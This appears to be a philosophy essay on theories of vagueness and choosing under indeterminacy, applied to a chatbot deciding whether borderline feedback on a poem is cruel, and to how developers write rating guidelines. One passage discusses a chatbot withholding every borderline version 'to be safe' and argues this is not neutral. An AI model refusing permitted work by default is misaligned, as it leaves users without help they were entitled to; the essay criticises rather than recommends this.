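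If Williamson is right, there is an answer but nobody can know it. A fallible adviser could still be useful without knowing it. One who was right 60 per cent of the time would be worth 1 to the teacher, and one who was right 52 per cent of the time would be worth 0.2. But Wright observed that people don't seem to have even a justified opinion about where the boundary is, which suggests that advisers would do little better than chance on a case this close to it. A technological epistemicist can be more hopeful about future advisers. On the views that deny there is a fact about version 50, no adviser could ever have the answer.

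This assumes that the teacher should care whether the note is cruel in addition to caring how much it will hurt, why she wrote it and what it will teach. Andrew Bacon argues that she shouldn't. According to Sud's *Vagueness, Normativity, and Inescapable Questions*, Bacon thinks that once someone's preferences take account of all the precise facts, it is irrational for her to care about any further vague one. For instance, someone who knows exactly how many hairs Harry has shouldn't also hope that he counts as bald.

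If Bacon is right, the note's being cruel can't by itself change the value of sending it from 10 to −10. The adviser's answer would then be worth nothing, even if epistemicism were true. This seems right for "cruel", because it is hard to say what the teacher would gain from learning that a note whose effects she fully understands falls just below the boundary.

Spencer (2022), in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, asks whether it can ever be rational to desire something vague for its own sake. The best candidates are moral, such as a teacher's wish to have acted permissibly. Sud suggests instead that people go straight from judging that they ought to do something to doing it, without a separate desire to do what they ought. On either explanation, the teacher has more reason to seek an answer about what she may do than about what "cruel" covers.

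She also has good reason to seek facts that someone can supply. If sending the note is worth 10 when the poet is an adult and −10 when he is nine, and she has no idea which he is, his age is worth 5 to her too, and she can learn it by asking. Developers with money for another thousand ratings of version 50 might do better to spend it finding out how such notes affect their recipients.

### Rules for choosing without an answer

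In *Ethical Vagueness and Practical Reasoning*, Dunaway (2017) argues that people can't avoid ethically vague cases and finds it attractive to maximise expected moral value in them. He thinks this approach gives definite advice, but that the advice depends on which theory of vagueness is true.

An epistemicist still has to decide whether to treat her doubt about a borderline case like doubt about a fact or like doubt about what is valuable. Suppose version 50 of a note is worth either 10 or −10, while a gentler one, version 44, is certainly not cruel and is worth 3. If her doubt about version 50 is like doubt about a fact, sending it has an expected value of 0, so she should send version 44. But Williams thinks that doubt about what is valuable should play no part in the calculation. If her doubt is of that kind, she isn't in a position to know which note she should send. Given epistemicism,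 he leans towards treating indeterminacy in moral rules as factual uncertainty, though he knows of no compelling argument either way.

People who give up classical logic or bivalence can sometimes avoid the problem by wording a rule carefully. Williams imagines a bower bird that wants as many blue things as possible. It can peck right to create one blue object, or peck left to create two that are borderline blue. If each blue thing is worth 1, it is indeterminate which option is better. But if the bird counts only things *of which it is true* that they are blue, a believer in truth-value gaps can say that the borderline objects count for nothing and the bird should peck right. A degree theorist can instead add up degrees of blueness. Two objects that are blue to degree 0.6 are worth 1.2, so the bird should peck left, but at degree 0.4 they are worth 0.8 and it should peck right.

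The rules "never send cruel feedback" and "never send feedback if it is true that it is cruel" differ in the same way. On a gap theory, the second rule permits version 50, while "send feedback only if it is true that it is not cruel" forbids it. A developer who accepts gaps can therefore get a verdict by choosing her wording, but in doing so she also chooses a policy. Williams admits that the method doesn't extend naturally to weighing different values, such as usefulness and kindness. Higher-order vagueness can also bring the problem back.

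Sometimes it is indeterminate what a person may do, however carefully she words the rules. A gap theorist could then permit any option unless it is true that the option is forbidden. Williams tests this rule with someone who has promised the bower bird something blue and can bring it either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. Surely she should bring the spoon, but the rule also permits the fork. A degree theorist can simply say that she should choose whichever option is permissible to the highest degree.

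Williams's own proposal keeps classical logic. He assumes that one way of sharpening the vague terms is correct, but that it is indeterminate which one. Someone facing a borderline case has to make up her mind, and may choose any option that is not determinately impermissible. This involves more than picking one of two equally good biscuits, because a teacher who makes up her mind to send version 50 judges that it isn't cruel and resolves to act on that judgement in similar cases. Her resolution resembles one of MacFarlane's plans, except that, for Williams, it remains indeterminate whether her judgement is accurate.

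Williams defends the rule by asking who could criticise the agent. To say that she did wrong, a critic would have to take a side on whether version 50 is cruel, which a neutral person doesn't do. She may still feel uneasy, because she could just as easily have made the opposite decision, which she now judges would have been a mistake. Williams uses this to explain why she should bring the bower bird the spoon. The fork is permitted, but a good person avoids relying on an arbitrary judgement when she has a reliable way of doing right. This gives the correct result, although it is odd that the rule for choosing needs a claim about character to reach it.

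The earlier paper in which he developed the theory, Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, makes it easier to see how his advice differs from an epistemicist's. Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter a machine that will change him so much that it will be indeterminate whether Omega, the person who comes out, is him. For a small payment now, Alpha can make Omega rich. Otherwise he can spend the money on a party before he goes in. Williams assigns these values:

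| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha pays | 100 | −100 |
| Alpha has the party | 10 | −90 |

If the machine gave Alpha a 50 per cent chance of survival, the expected value would be 0 for paying and −40 for the party, so he should pay. But in the actual case Alpha knows that it is indeterminate which column describes what will happen, and Williams doesn't think this gives Alpha probabilities to use. On Williams's model, a rational Alpha could sometimes pay and sometimes refuse if someone repeatedly wiped his memory and offered him the same deal.

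He also argues against refusing every time regardless of how rich Omega would become. If survival matters to Alpha, always refusing amounts to treating Omega as somebody else. Similarly, a chatbot that withholds every borderline version "to be safe" acts as if cruelty began where the borderline cases do. This may be a good policy if hurtful notes do lasting damage, but it isn't neutral about where to draw the line.

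Changing the stakes for version 50 shows where the advice differs. Suppose it would now help the poet so much that sending it is worth 30 if it isn't cruel, and still −10 if it is:

| Approach | Sending is worth 10 or −10 | Sending is worth 30 or −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Credence of 50 per cent | a tie | send |
| Credences from 40 to 60 per cent | no single verdict | send |
| Gap theory, forbidding only what is truly cruel | may send | may send |
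| Williams's rule | either, then stick to it | either, then stick to it |

In the second column, sending the note has an expected value between 6 and 14 for every credence from 40 to 60 per cent. An expected-value maximiser must therefore send it, but Williams's rule still permits the teacher to withhold it. So the theories can lead to different actions, at least when the gains and losses are unequal.

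Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, propose another permissive rule, meant for people who think the correct theory of value may be indeterminate. Under their rule, an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to permissible preferences. If the teacher may give usefulness any weight from 40 to 60 per cent, she could choose either the blunt note or the warm one.

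The second half of Williams's advice, that the teacher must stick to her decision, is disputed. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* objects to his theory and defends the view that no norm of rationality is essentially about how a person's states fit together over time. On that view, an arbitrary decision on Monday does not by itself oblige her to decide the same way on Friday.

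This matters more for a chatbot that faces similar choices a million times. If it decided each case separately, some poets would receive version 50 and others with the same needs would not. The company has other reasons to avoid this, since poets could complain of unfairness and teachers couldn't predict what the chatbot would send. The company can therefore adopt a fixed line without settling whether rationality requires one.

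### Questions that an agent cannot put aside

Sud doubts that philosophers should be looking for special decision rules. He starts from a difference between "bald" and "ought". Someone who accepts that Harry is borderline bald seems confused if she keeps wondering whether he is bald. Sud says that judging the case borderline "closes" the question. But suppose Regina is on her way to a party she has promised to attend when a stranger with a moderately serious problem asks for help. Even if she knows all the relevant facts and knows that she will never find the answer, she can still sensibly wonder what she ought to do.

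Sud borrows a comparison from the philosopher Hartry Field to argue that ignorance can't explain the difference. Nobody will ever know the seventeenth digit of the temperature at the hottest point inside the sun, but people can wonder about it without confusion. An epistemicist therefore needs a further explanation of why wondering about Harry is odd.

Sud's own explanation builds on Matti Eklund's view that vague words have inconsistent rules. The rules for "bald" might require speakers to call a man with no hair bald, to call a man with 50,000 hairs not bald, and never to let a single hair make a difference. A speaker can escape the contradiction by breaking the last rule or by refusing to ask whether the men in the middle are bald. Sud thinks refusing is better. A speaker who refuses is a little like William III, who had no opinion about nuclear war because he never distinguished it from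 other kinds of war.

Regina loses very little by refusing to ask whether Harry is bald, because she can ask how many hairs he has instead. She has no such substitute for the question of what she ought to do. If someone invented two precise words, "ought1" and "ought2", and told her that she ought1 to help the stranger but ought2 to go to the party, she would still have to decide which to do. Sud argues that she can't avoid this decision by refusing to ask what to do, because refusing amounts to acting on a whim. That would be rational only if she had decided that acting on a whim was permissible, and she hasn't.

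"Cruel" is probably closer to "bald" here, since Sud allows that evaluative words such as "generous" can have borderline cases that close the question. The teacher can stop asking whether version 50 is cruel, but not whether to send it. If moral indeterminacy consists in resistance to inquiry, as Gamester proposes, she may have a good reason to stop asking that too, but she will still have to either send the note or not.

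Sud concludes that Regina's continuing perplexity is no evidence of a hidden answer. He thinks philosophers who feel it would do better to live with it than to keep constructing elaborate rules to relieve it. This is a fair warning to anyone who expects a decision rule to reveal what Regina ought to do. It is less effective against Williams, who doesn't claim to have found a hidden answer. He offers his rule as advice for people who lack one, and by Sud's own argument Regina cannot avoid choosing.

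### Three theories and three kinds of feedback

If nobody can find a line, somebody has to draw one, and developers then have to decide whose feedback to use. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, connect theories of vagueness with different kinds of feedback:

| Theory of vagueness | Associated standard | Feedback it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | there is a correct ranking of options to discover | preference learning |
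| Ontic incomparabilism | values are plural and no scheme covers them all | refusal |
| Semantic indeterminism | concepts are fuzzy and communities define them | equitable outcomes |

Preference learning means inferring what people want from their choices. Refusal means rejecting a system outright, as some critics do with facial recognition. Developers who aim at equitable outcomes look for and try to reduce biases in how a system treats different groups.

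The first pairing depends on the claim that more information may help locate a boundary. Williamson denies this for vague words, so if he is right about "cruel", records of what people prefer won't locate its boundary. The pairing fits much better with either technological epistemicism or the view that "permissible" refers to one highly natural property that a more discerning judge could recognise.

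Dobbe and colleagues have a stronger argument about comparisons. If "better" has no real gaps, then for any two notes, one is better or they are equally good. This resembles the assumption in standard decision theory that an agent can rank every pair of options. But one note can in fact be better even if the person choosing has no preference between them. Preference learning doesn't require epistemicism either, since a supervaluationist can infer several permissible sets of weights from the same choices.

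The other pairings are even looser. Someone can believe that "safe" has a sharp boundary and reject facial recognition because it falls on the unsafe side. Someone who thinks moral vagueness exists in the world can still think that some acts are clearly wrong, and could reject a clearly harmful system without appealing to vagueness. Semantic indecision also gives no one a reason to favour equal outcomes, a moral aim that people can hold on any theory of meaning.

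One problem is that Dobbe and colleagues use "vagueness" for the lack of agreed categories for deciding whether a system is safe, which includes conflicts of interest and value that don't involve a sorites series. But their practical proposal doesn't depend on the pairings. Drawing on Ruth Chang's idea of parity, they want developers to combine several kinds of feedback and give the people affected a way to object. A developer with any philosophical view could do this, and would probably learn more about the effects of version 50 than from another round of yes-or-no votes.

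### Whether the theories matter to practice

Silk (2019) argues in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law* that theories of vagueness have fewer consequences for law than philosophers usually think, which is a general reason to distrust such pairings.

Scott Soames imagines a sign that bans vehicles from a park. In one version of the case, officials want less pollution, and in the other they want fewer accidents on crowded paths. A judge should apparently allow skateboards in the first version and ban them in the second. Soames argues that an epistemicist judge can't do this, because on that view "vehicle" already has an exact boundary, and skateboards are more like vehicles than not. Silk replies that the officials' purpose may be one of the facts about usage that fix the boundary, so different purposes can justify different verdicts.

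He also denies that epistemicism gives every legal question a single right answer. Suppose "vehicle" has an exact boundary that nobody can know, but a legal system lets judges decide borderline cases either way. A judge could then consider more than the existing law. Conversely, someone who thinks ordinary usage leaves the boundary open can hold that judges must treat legal usage as exact. In both cases, the practical result depends on a rule about judging, not on the theory of vagueness. The public may find a verdict arbitrary whether the law was indeterminate or merely unknowable.

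Much of this also applies to AI developers. Epistemicists and supervaluationists can both instruct a chatbot to ask a human about borderline feedback. A company can cap its product's feedback at version 47 without claiming that version 48 is cruel.

But a rater, unlike a judge settling a case, doesn't have the authority to make a note cruel by calling it cruel. So the theories can matter more when developers interpret their data, such as when deciding whether to count minority votes as errors. Silk's argument is also about *linguistic* vagueness. If morality itself is indeterminate, or has an exact line that nobody knows, a company's decision can settle what its chatbot will do but not whether doing it is morally permissible.

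Silk and Dunaway reach compatible conclusions because they ask different questions. Silk shows that almost any theory of vagueness can fit almost any practice if we are free to choose the other rules. Dunaway keeps one rule fixed, to maximise expected moral value, and the theory then matters because it affects the probabilities. A developer who hasn't decided how to treat borderline cases can't settle that by choosing a theory of vagueness alone. But once she adopts a rule that requires a probability that version 50 is cruel, she needs to know whether there is a fact for her to be uncertain about.

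### Writing the line into guidelines

Developers can also decide how to treat borderline cases before they collect any ratings. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes *prescriptive* guidelines, which give raters one detailed definition to follow, from *descriptive* ones, which let raters interpret a word for themselves. The paper describes how OpenAI gave human reviewers detailed instructions, with edge cases and examples, about political bias and controversial topics in ChatGPT. Another team based its definition of "safety" on Google's AI Principles. A guideline for summaries told raters to prefer the present tense.

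Under a prescriptive guideline, version 50 can have a right answer that some raters miss. Suppose the company's guideline is to mark feedback as cruel if it mocks the poet, and version 50 contains one mocking adjective. The 45 raters who said no would be mistaken about the company's rule, not about cruelty. This boundary is knowable because somebody chose it, as with the weight limit for heavy goods vehicles.

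The rule also moves some of the vagueness into the word "mocks", which has borderline cases of its own. Kirk and colleagues report that detailed guidelines don't fully eliminate disagreement. In one project, raters agreed poorly even though they had precise definitions of qualities such as coherence and safety.

A descriptive guideline suits a developer who wants to know how people use "cruel", or how their moral views differ. It doesn't tell her what the chatbot should send, so she must still choose a cut-off later, perhaps with less public scrutiny than a written definition would receive. Kirk and colleagues ask developers to state whether they regard disagreement as something to study or noise to remove. If the developer sets the cut-off at version 48, she could state who chose it and for what purpose, so that a poet who receives version 47 knows whom to ask to change it.
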